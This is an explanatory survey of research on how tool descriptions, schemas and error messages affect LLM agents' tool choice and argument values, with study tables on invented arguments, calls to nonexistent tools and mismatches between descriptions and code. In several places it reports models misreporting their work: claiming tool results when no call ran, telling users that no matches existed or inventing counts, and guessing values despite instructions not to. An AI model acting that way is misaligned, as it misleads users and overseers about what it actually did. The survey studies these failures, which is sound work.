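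Adding facts to tool descriptions can also reduce real errors of choice. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examined agents that use a more powerful tool than the task requires, such as opening a document with a tool that can also delete it. When the descriptions stated each tool's privilege level and cost, the rate of such choices on the study's strict measure fell 19.3 percentage points from 38.4% in Qwen3.5-397B. It fell about 13 points in DeepSeek-v3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and 3.3 points in GPT-5.2, which was more than half of that model's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the mistake only 1.5% of the time with the original descriptions, so it had little room to improve.

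## How do vague descriptions lead to invented arguments?

After choosing a tool, a model has to write the arguments. The input schema specifies which parameters are required and their types, but the description is supposed to explain what the values mean. If the schema defines `city` only as text, then "Oslo", "my sister's town" and "unknown" are all valid. When the description doesn't explain which kind of value is needed, the model still has to fill in `city`, so it writes the value that seems most likely given the request, the tool definition and its training.

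The guessed value is often right, so guessing can go unnoticed for a long time. A call with a wrong guess looks the same as a correct one, because a tool call has no place to record that the model was guessing.

### How a required field prompts a guess

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how much the required field itself contributes to invented answers. Thirteen models read social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in ordinary prose. When it had to fill in a JSON form with a required field for sentiment, it made one up in all 40 trials. When the form also accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, it never made one up.

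Most other models made little use of that option. The nine open-weight models made up a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment. When the fields were required, four of them inferred it anyway, although each model had only ten trials.

The type of field also affects whether a model invents an argument. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about support calls that nobody had transcribed. It always picked a sentiment from the fixed list, but it never invented a customer quote. Instead, it wrote "no quote available" in the text field. A fixed list doesn't allow that kind of answer unless one of its values means "unknown".

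These were forms rather than tool calls, and a model with tools can usually ask a question instead of making a call. The figures therefore probably overstate the problem for tools, except in applications that force the model to make one.

### Three tools and three bad values

Hasan and colleagues give the example of a share-price tool whose description mentions "start and end" without defining either. In their scenario, the tool works well in development, when people ask for the last month of prices, because its `period` parameter can express that. But when users ask about last March, the model requests several years of prices. The results include the answer, but responses become slow and expensive. The modified server that fixes this makes the two dates explicit arguments, so the fix may involve the schema as well as the description's wording.

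In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models similarly fell back on the values listed in the description. They gave twelve models a live car-search service whose description read "Vehicle condition: used or new." The service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars, but the description omitted it. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 calls. The service returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind.

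The second tool looks up when a scientific work came out. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a user asks about Newton's law of universal gravitation, and the model passes "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the `work_title`, but the tool needs the title of the publication. Once the description specifies the "full title", the model passes *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. The new wording works because the model can already match the law to the book in which Newton published it. For an obscure paper, the same wording might only produce a more formal-looking guess.

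The third is Anthropic's weather tool. A model may pass it New York when the user hasn't named a city. The parameter's description clearly asks for a city and state, with "San Francisco, CA" as an example, and the guess follows that format exactly. Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet is more likely to ask for the city when the prompt tells it to think before calling a tool.

Only New York is an invented argument in the strict sense. The user supplied the name of Newton's law, and several years of prices do include last March. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, uses a similar definition, counting a value as fabricated only if the grader cannot trace it to any source, including the user's words, earlier tool results, simple arithmetic and standard conversions. The benchmark gives its lowest rating when a fabricated value goes to a tool that changes something, even if the call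 succeeds. A guessed account number in a bank transfer could send money to a stranger, which is more serious than the moment wasted by a guessed city in a weather lookup.

### Which causes can wording fix?

Bad values have several causes, and a better description helps with some far more than others.

| Cause | Example | What wording can do | When to ask the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstated format or allowed values | A date parameter with no date format | State the format or list the values | Rarely |
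| Unstated source of the value | A network ID that only another tool returns | Name the tool that supplies it | If no tool can supply it |
| Hidden dependence between parameters | An approval code needed only for large transfers | State the rule | If only the user has the missing value |
| Information the user never gave | A weather request with no city | Set a default, or tell the model to ask | Usually |

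An unstated format can lead to wrong results without causing an error. One people-search service that Li, Guo and colleagues tested expects a company's size as `51,200`, meaning 51 to 200 employees. With that value, a search for vice presidents returned 28,417 people. With the more natural `51-200`, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, because the service had ignored the filter and reported success. The description could specify the required punctuation in one sentence.

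A developer who knows the system can easily leave out where an argument's value comes from because it seems obvious. On a cloud platform, for example, the ID of a virtual network comes from the tool that lists networks. Without this information, a model may make up an ID in the right format or pass the network's display name instead. The description can include where to get the ID, but the developer of an MCP server can safely name only tools on that server.

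Dependence between parameters is harder to express. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer that needs a compliance code if the amount is over $10,000. A developer can put this rule in the description. Since July 2026, MCP has also let developers write such conditions into the schema, roughly like this:

```json
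"if": {
  "required": ["amount"],
  "properties": { "amount": { "exclusiveMinimum": 10000 } }
},
"then": { "required": ["compliance_approval_code"] }
```

Software can now reject a large transfer that has no code. But the condition also makes the code a required field, and a model without a code may invent one. The foundation's demonstration avoids this by accepting a single code and publishing it in the schema, which no real bank could do. In a real system, the server has to check the code, and the model has to get it from someone authorised to give it.

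A description cannot supply a city that the user has not mentioned, but the developer can use it to tell the model to ask. The developer can also make the parameter optional and state a default, such as the user's saved location. A default location is fine for a weather lookup, but a payment tool should not have a default recipient.

Many public tools have these gaps. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API documents, which describe online services to programmers. Beyond a basic type, only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that software could check, and about 29% had no description. Guo and colleagues looked for five kinds of useful information in the descriptions of 4,585 tools, including limits on values and dependencies between parameters. Each kind appeared in fewer than 12% of the original descriptions.

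### What happens without parameter descriptions?

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, removed information from tool-use tasks and counted the errors. They started with 600 successful runs for each of four models and changed one thing at a time. In one condition they deleted the descriptions of the required parameters, and in another they deleted the first detail from the user's request. In a third they only restyled the field names in the tools' outputs, so it serves as a rough baseline.

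The table gives the percentage of runs in which a value did not match the task ("wrong") and the percentage in which the model left out an argument it needed ("missing").

| Model | Cosmetic change: wrong / missing | No parameter descriptions: wrong / missing | User detail removed: wrong / missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.0 / 6.7 | 19.0 / 9.7 | 58.2 / 7.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.2 / 5.2 | 15.8 / 15.3 | 51.3 / 9.3 |
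| Qwen2.5-Plus | 6.8 / 2.7 | 7.8 / 5.3 | 41.7 / 3.2 |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 8.7 / 22.2 | 55.2 / 5.7 |

Deleting the descriptions mainly made the models leave arguments out, and wrong values clearly increased only in ToolLLaMA-v2. Deleting a detail from the request led to many more wrong values but only slightly more missing arguments. These models therefore invented far more values when the request lacked a detail than when the descriptions were missing.

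That contrast comes partly from the experiment's design. Once the user's detail is removed, almost any value the model writes will be wrong. The test had no user who could answer a question, so asking would not have completed the task. The parameters kept their names and types, which often reveal what a missing description would have explained. All four models are also old now.

A newer experiment suggests that descriptions matter more for some tools than for others. Liu and colleagues found that deleting every description hardly affected success on their own set of tasks. On BFCL, however, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 73% to 50% and that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 33% to 23%. One likely reason is that many of the schemas in their own set list the allowed values, so a model can choose between "heat", "cool" and "auto" without a description of the parameter. The BFCL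 figures count whole calls, so they reflect some wrong tool choices as well as wrong arguments.

### How often do strong models get arguments wrong?

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, built a benchmark that tests only how well a model fills in a tool's arguments. It gives the model the name of the tool to call, the schema, the instruction and the outputs of earlier calls. The benchmark has 1,022 items based on 81 tools for managing cloud networks. Some items come from human-verified records of an AI agent's diagnostic work, and the rest are synthetic.

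A fixed rule sorts the items into five levels of difficulty based on how deeply the arguments are nested, how many depend on another argument, and how many come from an earlier tool's output. About half of the items are in the two hardest levels.

In one item, a database has been raising alerts about slow queries, and the user wants its performance curves from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model must take the database's ID from an earlier output, translate the user's description into three metric names, and convert the times to UTC, which moves the start to the previous day. The paper's difficulty levels are only a rough guide. It presents this item as an example from the hardest level, although the arguments are not nested and the published rule would put it no higher than the fourth.

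Yu and colleagues tested four leading models on 293 of the items. An exact match requires every argument to be right, while the field score gives partial credit.

| Model | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, three examples | Field score, no examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4% | 34.5% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4% | 41.3% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.5% | 38.9% | 73.8% |
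| Qwen3.6-Plus | 39.2% | 39.2% | 67.5% |

The exact-match figures are lower than the models' accuracy on single arguments. If a call has five arguments and each is right 77% of the time, independently of the others, the whole call is right about 27% of the time. Exact matching may also reject some calls that would have worked, as it does on BFCL. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

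The benchmark never varies the descriptions, so it can't show how many of these errors better wording would prevent, but it does show where descriptions matter. Yu and colleagues note that the rules about which arguments depend on each other are rarely in a form that software can check. These rules are usually in the description, and a model that misreads it has no other source for them.

The study also found that a model's internal activity can signal that it is about to write a wrong value. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity just before the model wrote each value. Given one right value and one wrong value, the classifier ranked the right one higher about 99% of the time, compared with about 91% for the probability that the model assigned to its own output. A developer could in principle use such a signal to decide when the model should stop and ask. But the classifier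 has to be trained for each set of tools, and its performance dropped to 77% on a different benchmark.

### What does a strict schema prevent?

Some systems enforce the schema while the model writes, a technique called constrained decoding. Before each token, the software rules out every continuation that would break the schema, and the model chooses among the rest.

Suppose a model is about to fill in the weather tool's `unit`, with made-up probabilities of 0.45 for `celsius`, 0.35 for `fahrenheit` and 0.20 for `kelvin`. The schema allows only the first two, so the software removes `kelvin` and rescales the others:

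```
celsius:    0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.56
fahrenheit: 0.35 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.44
```

Real systems do this token by token, so the results can differ a little. In either case the call can no longer contain `kelvin`, but the model is no better at telling which unit the user wants. Enforcement has even less effect on the `city` parameter, because the schema allows any text, including "New York".

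Experiments support this. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs in five small models from 79–93% to 100%. It fixed mistakes such as a number written as text, but not missing calls. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcement did not change BFCL accuracy for models whose calls were already valid. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports BFCL calls that satisfied the schema but had the wrong value, such as an allowed option that didn't fit the request.

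Enforcing the schema does little for strong models because they seldom break it. When Yu and colleagues audited seven leading models, only 2.1% of the failed calls violated the schema. The rest followed it but contained wrong values.

Enforcement can also make a model less likely to decline when no tool is needed. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, restricted three small Qwen3 models to a list of tool names plus "None". They became better at picking the right tool when one was needed, but in four of six tests they correctly declined less often than with unrestricted answers, by as much as 29.5 percentage points. This result is about the choice of tool, and nobody has shown that the same happens with arguments.

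Checking a call after the model has written it is a separate safeguard. Li, Guo and colleagues sent deliberately flawed calls to services from 27 vendors. All 111 calls that broke a rule in the schema produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in the description failed without one. The errors from the schema check also listed the allowed values, which a model can use to correct the call.

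### One parameter in four versions

The people-search service has a `department` parameter that shows what each improvement adds. Here are four ways to define it, adapted from the real one:

```
1. "department": { "type": "string" }

2. "department": { "type": "string",
     "description": "Department in lowercase, e.g. 'executive'." }

3. "department": { "type": "string",
     "description": "Department in lowercase.",
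     "enum": ["executive", "hr", "it", "legal", "sales", ...] }

4. "department": { "type": "string",
     "description": "Department in lowercase. If the request
                     does not indicate one, ask the user.",
     "enum": ["executive", "hr", "it", "legal", "sales", ...] }
```

Suppose the parameter is required. One user wants people in information security, whom the service files under `it`. Another just wants somebody to contact at a company. These are the likely results:

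| Version | People in information security | Somebody to contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Bare string | `Information Security`, no results | A guess in any form |
| 2. Format stated | `information_security`, no results | `executive`, copied from the example |
| 3. Allowed values listed | `it`, correct | A valid guess, such as `sales` |
| 4. Told to ask | `it`, correct | The model asks which department |

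The first column of results is well supported for the second and third versions. Li, Guo and colleagues found eighteen values that the service would accept, but its real description gave only one: "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." Across the twelve models, all 88 attempts used a value that the service did not recognise. After the researchers listed the values in the schema, none of 89 attempts did. For two other parameters, whose descriptions already gave the values in prose, only 9 of 178 attempts failed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model the values, whether in the description or in the schema.

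The researchers chose requests whose natural wording was not on the list, so the 88 failures don't show that the parameter always fails. A search for people in marketing would probably have succeeded. The researchers also work for or with the company that runs the platform used in the tests, although the results don't make the services on it look good.

Models rarely recovered from the failed searches. In a test where they could see the results and try again, 94 runs ended with no matches. The models had tried another value in only 11 of these, typically moving from "information security" to "security" to "cybersecurity", and never tried `it`. In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a number.

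Even when the description lists the allowed values, a model may choose a valid department that is the wrong one. The test could miss this error because it counted a call as a success if the service recognised the value. The list has no entry for finance, for example, so a model that must choose from it may pick the nearest match, as the models did with certified pre-owned cars. Adding a value such as `other` would help only if the service could handle it.

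Nobody has tested the fourth version on this service. Usman's results are a reason for caution because, when a form required an answer, several models guessed despite being told not to. A model that can reply to the user can comply more easily, but developers should still test the instruction with requests that omit the department.

For a search, making `department` optional may be better, because a model that doesn't know the department can then leave it out and search the whole company. This doesn't work for every model, though. When Li, Guo and colleagues showed the models all twenty of the service's parameters, two models filled in a value they could not have known, such as the marker for the next page of results, in every call, while five others never did.

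## Does wording cause calls to tools that do not exist?

Models can make up tools as well as arguments, as in the earlier example of a call to `get_air_quality` for a question about smog. The evidence suggests that training is the main cause of such calls. Wording probably contributes, but few experiments test this directly.

### Three errors with one name

Researchers often call this error "tool hallucination", but they use the term for at least three different things:

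- calling a tool that nobody offered
- forcing an unsuitable tool onto a request, such as sending the smog question to `get_weather`
- misreporting what a tool returned, or reporting a result when no tool ran

A model can call a tool correctly and still misreport the result, so misreporting is not a calling error. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 2,500 conversations in which a tool had already returned its output, and had other models judge the answers. Some answers contradicted the output, added unsupported facts or left out what the user had asked for. In 23% of the faulty answers, the model offered or claimed an action that no available tool could perform, such as booking a table.

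The software around a model can also cause false reports. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measured how often models reported the result of a call that never ran, among runs with wrong answers. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. In 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model gave a wrong answer without a completed call, the model had written the call and the final answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) forced models to call a tool that returned unusable data. Almost all the variation in made-up values depended on whether the tool reported an error or returned the bad data with a success status.

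The term is so broad that percentages from different papers may not be comparable. *StateMirror* (2026) found a "hallucinated tool call" in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents, but it counts calls that rest on false assumptions about the agent's environment, so the tools may well have existed.

### Does training for reasoning make it worse?

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for each of 296 tools that only that tool could answer, and then withheld the tool in two tests. In the first, the model has no tools, and the user asks for the missing one by name, for example by telling the model to use `get_restaurant_address` to find a restaurant. In the second, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a weather question, and the user describes the task without naming a tool. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each answer acknowledged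 that the right tool was missing.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic tool-use tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The table gives the share of failed answers in each test and the model's score on the kind of task it was training for.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tools | Irrelevant tool | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
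| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, with a ban on unlisted tools in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, with further training to admit that a tool is missing | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The version that called tools directly is the main control. It had the same training data and rewards as the reasoning version, but its failure rates rose far less. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is more closely linked to the reasoning step than to reinforcement learning in general. However, the reasoning version also learned the task much better, so some of the increase may come from how much the model learned.

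Two other checks make simple explanations less likely. Training on mathematics problems, with no tools involved, also raised both failure rates. The reasoning version also had not become generally bad at following instructions, since its score on IFEval, a test of this ability, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Its score on BFCL's longer conversations rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so a model can evidently become worse at recognizing when it lacks a tool even as it gets better at using the tools it has.

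The researchers also compared eight pairs of existing models or settings, and the reasoning version failed more often in every pair. Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed best, but with reasoning its failure rate rose from 1.0% to 4.4% when it had no tools and from 15.5% to 21.3% when it had an irrelevant one. Some differences were tiny. Without tools, Qwen3-8B failed on 12 of the 296 requests with its thinking mode off and 16 with it on, which could easily be chance. Fan and colleagues found the opposite pattern, counting 97 invented tool names from their non-reasoning agent, all in two tasks, and none from their reasoning agent.

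### What this says about wording

In the test without tools, the system prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant." There were no tool descriptions to mislead the model, and the prompt was the same before and after training. Wording therefore cannot explain the increase from 34.8% to 90.2%.

The wording of the prompts may still have raised the failure rates overall. Users asked for the missing tool by name, which could encourage a model to act as if the tool existed. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the system prompt included "you need to conduct function calling to get the information", followed by "if needed", but no instruction for cases where no tool fits. Yin and colleagues did not test other versions of the user requests or the system prompt.

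Some failures in these tests involve no tool call. When asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, the original Qwen2.5-7B output text falsely stating that it had used the tool and found "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA", but made no call for software to run. The judge also counted a direct answer as a failure, even if it didn't mention a tool.

The ban read, "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." It prevented failures on only about eight of the 296 requests in the test without tools, and Yin and colleagues concluded that a simple prompt probably can't correct behaviour learned in training. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because a model could obey the ban in both tests and still fail. The ban doesn't forbid using the irrelevant tool, which is provided, or making up an address without a tool. An instruction to say when no suitable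 tool is available would have been a fairer test of what a prompt can do.

Further training worked better, but it lowered the task score from 0.45 to 0.34, so the model may have become too reluctant to use tools it did have.

### Expectations from training

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that, in published logs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called `apply_patch` 860 times, although no such tool was defined. The researchers attribute these calls to expectations the model acquired in training, and tried to work out which tools it expected. When they asked the model, it gave more than 170 names with the prefix `repo_browser`, most of them in under 2% of its answers, so they accepted a name only if the model also called that tool in practice.

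Qi and colleagues measured how such expectations interact with the tool definition. Their experiments on names, described earlier, included four recent models with reasoning switched off. The table shows how often each model chose a nonexistent or wrong tool, as a share of requests.

| Model | Original tools | Description reworded | Tool renamed | Similar tools added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
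| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 9.1% | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 10.1% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 11.7% | 25.6% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 14.6% | 31.4% | 20.3% |

Rewording the description of the right tool added five or six points, which is the most direct evidence here that wording causes selection errors. In the examples that Qi and colleagues print, the new text is harder to understand. For instance, "Send an email to a recipient" became "Push a formatted notification via SMTP protocol to the target mailbox". The result therefore suggests that obscure descriptions do harm, not that any rewording does.

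Giving the tool a deliberately unhelpful name, such as `msg_dispatch` instead of `send_email`, had three to four times the effect, even though the description stayed complete and accurate. In the researchers' illustration, the model keeps calling the tool by its old name, which no longer exists. A good description didn't reliably prevent this. But the rates count calls to nonexistent tools together with calls to wrong ones, so they don't show how often even GPT-6.1 Sol made up a name.

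### Hallucination escape

Some fixes for tool hallucination make these expectations stronger. Qi and colleagues tested five published methods, some of which retrain the model while others adjust its internal activity. All five reduced errors with the original tool definitions but increased them when the definitions changed. The researchers call this "hallucination escape", which they define as reducing errors under some definitions and increasing them under others, with no improvement on average.

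For example, one method cut Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 22.7% to 13.2% with the original tool definitions, but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% when the correct tool was renamed. Across six sets of definitions, the average error rate rose from 41.4% to 43.4%. A developer who tested only the original definitions would have seen the improvement but missed the overall increase in errors.

The same thing happened between related requests, such as asking for Brazil's capital and asking for its largest city, which have separate tools. When a method corrected the tool choice for one request in a pair, it caused a new error on the other about 40% of the time.

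The researchers' own method, EscapeGuard, checks the model's internal activity for a conflict between the tool it expects and the tools on its list. When it detects one, it increases the model's attention to the tool names and descriptions. Llama's error rate fell to 7.5% with the original tools, 8.1% with the reworded description and 8.6% with the new name. EscapeGuard leaves the definitions unchanged, so they already contained enough information for most of these choices. The gap between the original and reworded descriptions shrank from 8.8 points to 0.6. Much of the apparent effect of wording therefore seems to arise when a model relies on its expectations and makes too little use of the definition.

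EscapeGuard was less successful when no tool fitted the task. On 348 such tasks, it reduced the share in which the model made a call from 41.3% to 29.6% for Llama and from 37.4% to 26.3% for Qwen 3.5 9B.

### Can software detect a bad call?

A call to an unsuitable tool usually produces no error, so software needs another way to catch it. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect bad calls from the model's internal activity as it generated them.

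The researchers removed the correct call from recorded conversations, had the model write its own, and labelled that call bad if its tool name or arguments didn't match the original. They then trained a small classifier to recognize bad calls from activity in the model's last layer at the tool name, the arguments and the closing bracket. The classifier adds little computing time, and they compared it with a slower check that queries the model several times and looks for disagreement.

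| Model | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy if every call is approved | Bad calls caught by classifier | Bad calls caught by repeated runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 45% |

The second column of figures, calculated from the number of good and bad calls, shows why accuracy alone is misleading. For Qwen, a program that approved every call would be right more often than the classifier. About two-thirds of the Qwen calls that the classifier flagged were correct. Healy and colleagues say that, on all three models, their method catches more bad calls than repeated runs do, but they base this on an average over good and bad calls. For bad calls alone, the claim holds only for Qwen.

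The labels also combine wrong tools with wrong arguments, and none of the experiments changed a tool description, so the results can't show whether wording caused a bad call.

### What would a direct test look like?

If the description of `get_weather` ends with "for later dates, use `get_forecast`" but the application doesn't offer `get_forecast`, the model may copy the name and call a tool that doesn't exist. This could happen even if the server offers both tools, because the application may add a prefix and list the second tool as `weather_get_forecast` while the description still gives the old name.

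Few experiments isolate this problem. The closest evidence is the test in which users asked for a missing tool by name. The ordinary version of Kimi K2 failed on only 1.0% of those requests, so seeing a name does not by itself mislead a strong model very often. But the prompt in that test had no format for writing calls, and Gong and colleagues found that such a format can trigger a call by itself. A name in a real tool list might therefore mislead models more often.

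A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask a model about tomorrow's weather and offer it only `get_weather`, with one of three descriptions: one that mentions `get_forecast`, one that says "Current conditions only", and one that does neither. Counting the calls to each name would separate calls to nonexistent tools from calls to unsuitable ones.

There is also little direct evidence on descriptions that overstate what a tool can do. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gave models only irrelevant tools. The leading models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the rate for open models was 37.5%. The study did not vary the descriptions, so these figures don't show how many of the calls came from overbroad wording.

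The evidence on telling a model when *not* to use a tool is better. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models that had a narrow tool on questions outside its scope. Some refused to answer or tried to use the tool anyway. Adding an instruction to use the tool only when the question required it, and otherwise to answer from the model's own knowledge, restored most of the lost answers. But the instruction also made GPT-OSS 20B miss some calls it should have made. When the tool was needed, its call rate fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its share of answered questions fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

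That instruction was a general rule in the prompt. A specific limit in a tool description, such as "Does not report air quality", should have less effect on other requests. Haochuan Wang found that models follow clear limits on region and language, but the models tested had another tool that could do the job. It is less clear whether a model without such a tool would respond that it can't check the smog or still call a nonexistent `get_air_quality`.

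Developers can reduce calls to nonexistent tools through measures other than wording. *ToolRLA* (2026) combined a full list of valid tool names at every step, an error message that repeats the list after an invalid call, and training on examples of recovery. Calls to invented tools fell from about 8% to under 1% after further reinforcement learning, but the paper doesn't separate the effects of these measures. Constrained decoding can prevent invented names entirely, but it can also make a model less likely to decline.

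## What happens when a tool's text is wrong?

Most of the faulty descriptions discussed so far leave something out. Others are false, usually because of an honest mistake. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a public tool that is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates. The developer probably copied the description from another tool and forgot to change it.

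A model has a fair chance of spotting this mistake. The function is named `query_exchange_rates` and its parameters are `from_code` and `to_code`, so if the server passes those names on, the tool definition contradicts itself. A model can't detect some other mistakes before calling the tool, because nothing in the definition reveals them. One trading tool's description says that the user must approve each order before it goes through, but the code submits the order immediately.

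### Descriptions that don't match the code

Developers can change a tool's code without updating its description. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "Code-First, Description-Last" and see it in the 3,449 wrong parameter meanings their survey found. Mistakes also happen when a developer registers a tool with a server. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) puts 16 reported issues in this group, which includes faulty names, schemas and parameter definitions.

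Shi and colleagues checked 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. About 11% had no description at all, possibly because a common Python kit takes the description from a comment in the code and some developers don't write one. For the rest, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare each tool's text with its code twice, asking first whether the two agreed and then whether they disagreed. They used a third prompt to settle any difference between the answers.

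The direction of the question made a large difference. On 400 tools that people also checked, the first prompt alone caught 47% of the mismatches. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. Wang and colleagues asked only for problems in their survey, so their counts may include many false alarms.

With all three prompts, the checker found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with a description. Such tools appeared on 35% of the servers. The human reviewers disagreed with the checker on 8 of 200 tools it had flagged and 5 of 200 it had passed. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, about 2,200 tools (13%) have a mismatch, and the checker misses about one in six of them. The paper reports that the checker finds 97% of mismatches, but it had flagged half of the tools in the reviewed sample, compared with 11.2% of the collection, which makes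 its misses look rarer than they are.

In the most common kind of mismatch (35% of cases), the description includes something that the code doesn't do. About a quarter of the cases involve an undisclosed side effect, such as changing a file's permissions while saving it. Some verdicts are debatable. Shi and colleagues fault a tool with the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" because it uploads the file to an outside service, but "local" describes the file and not clearly the conversion.

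### What do agents do when the two disagree?

Shi and colleagues inferred the consequences from the code and did not run agents on the faulty tools. The best test of what agents do concerns skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent reads before a task. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 49 real flaws in public skills, most of them contradictions between two parts of a skill or between a skill and its environment. For each flaw, they wrote a task that would expose it and made a copy of the skill that fixed it with as few changes as possible. Three models attempted every task three times with no skill, with the flawed skill and with the repaired one.

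The scores below are the average share of automatic checks that the result passed. The last two columns are for the runs with the flawed skill.

| Model | No skill | Flawed skill | Repaired skill | Followed the flaw and failed | Met the flaw and recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 12% | 56% |

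All three models did much better with a flawed skill than with none, so documentation with one mistake can still help. The strongest model, DeepSeek, read the flawed text as often as the others but recovered about twice as often.

Of the 97 runs in which an agent failed because it followed a flaw in the documentation, 41 involved documented behavior that the code did not implement, more than any other kind of flaw. Where the documentation and the code contradicted each other, agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs. Perhaps a contradiction is easier to notice because the agent has two versions to compare.

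These rates may not hold for tools. The tasks were designed to trigger the flaws, so failures were more common than they would be in ordinary use. But an agent with a skill can open the scripts and see what they do, while a model that calls a tool never sees the code. The repairs also often changed the code to match the text, so the gains do not measure the effect of better wording.

### Advice that the agent can't follow

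Xu and Wu (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on error messages, which a tool's developer also writes and a model also reads. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, they first collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Of these, 949 give the caller a next step, and about half of those steps depend on something the server can't detect, such as whether the caller has a terminal.

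Many of the servers are thin layers over older web services, and their messages are still written for human programmers. Of the 67 steps for credential errors, 62 require running a terminal command, changing a configuration or visiting a web page. A coding agent may be able to do these things, but an agent that can only call the server's tools can't. In 12 cases, the server had a tool that could have fixed the problem, but the message didn't mention it.

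The experiment recreates that situation with conversations from BFCL. The researchers replayed each one up to a certain call, made the call fail, and let the model continue from the same point with one of six error texts. In one scenario, the model tries to create a support ticket after its login has expired. It logged in earlier in the conversation, so it has the credentials, and `ticket_login` is on its list of tools. The six texts were:

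- a bare notice: "Operation failed."
- the cause: no authenticated session exists
- the cause and general advice: "Please re-authorize to continue."
- the cause and the right tool: "Call ticket_login first."
- the cause and a wrong tool: "Call close_ticket first."
- the cause and a step outside the model's tools: "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth"

There were 24 scenarios for each of seven kinds of failure, and five OpenAI models tried each text three times, for 15,120 runs in all. A run counted as a recovery if every simulated system ended the turn in the correct state. Xu and Wu also tested a filter, in which the small model GPT-6 Luna deleted any advice from the error message before the agent read it. The recovery rates for expired credentials were:

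| Model | Cause only | Terminal command added | Loss in points | Login tool named | Command filtered out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 | 88% | 85% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 37 | 84% | 82% |

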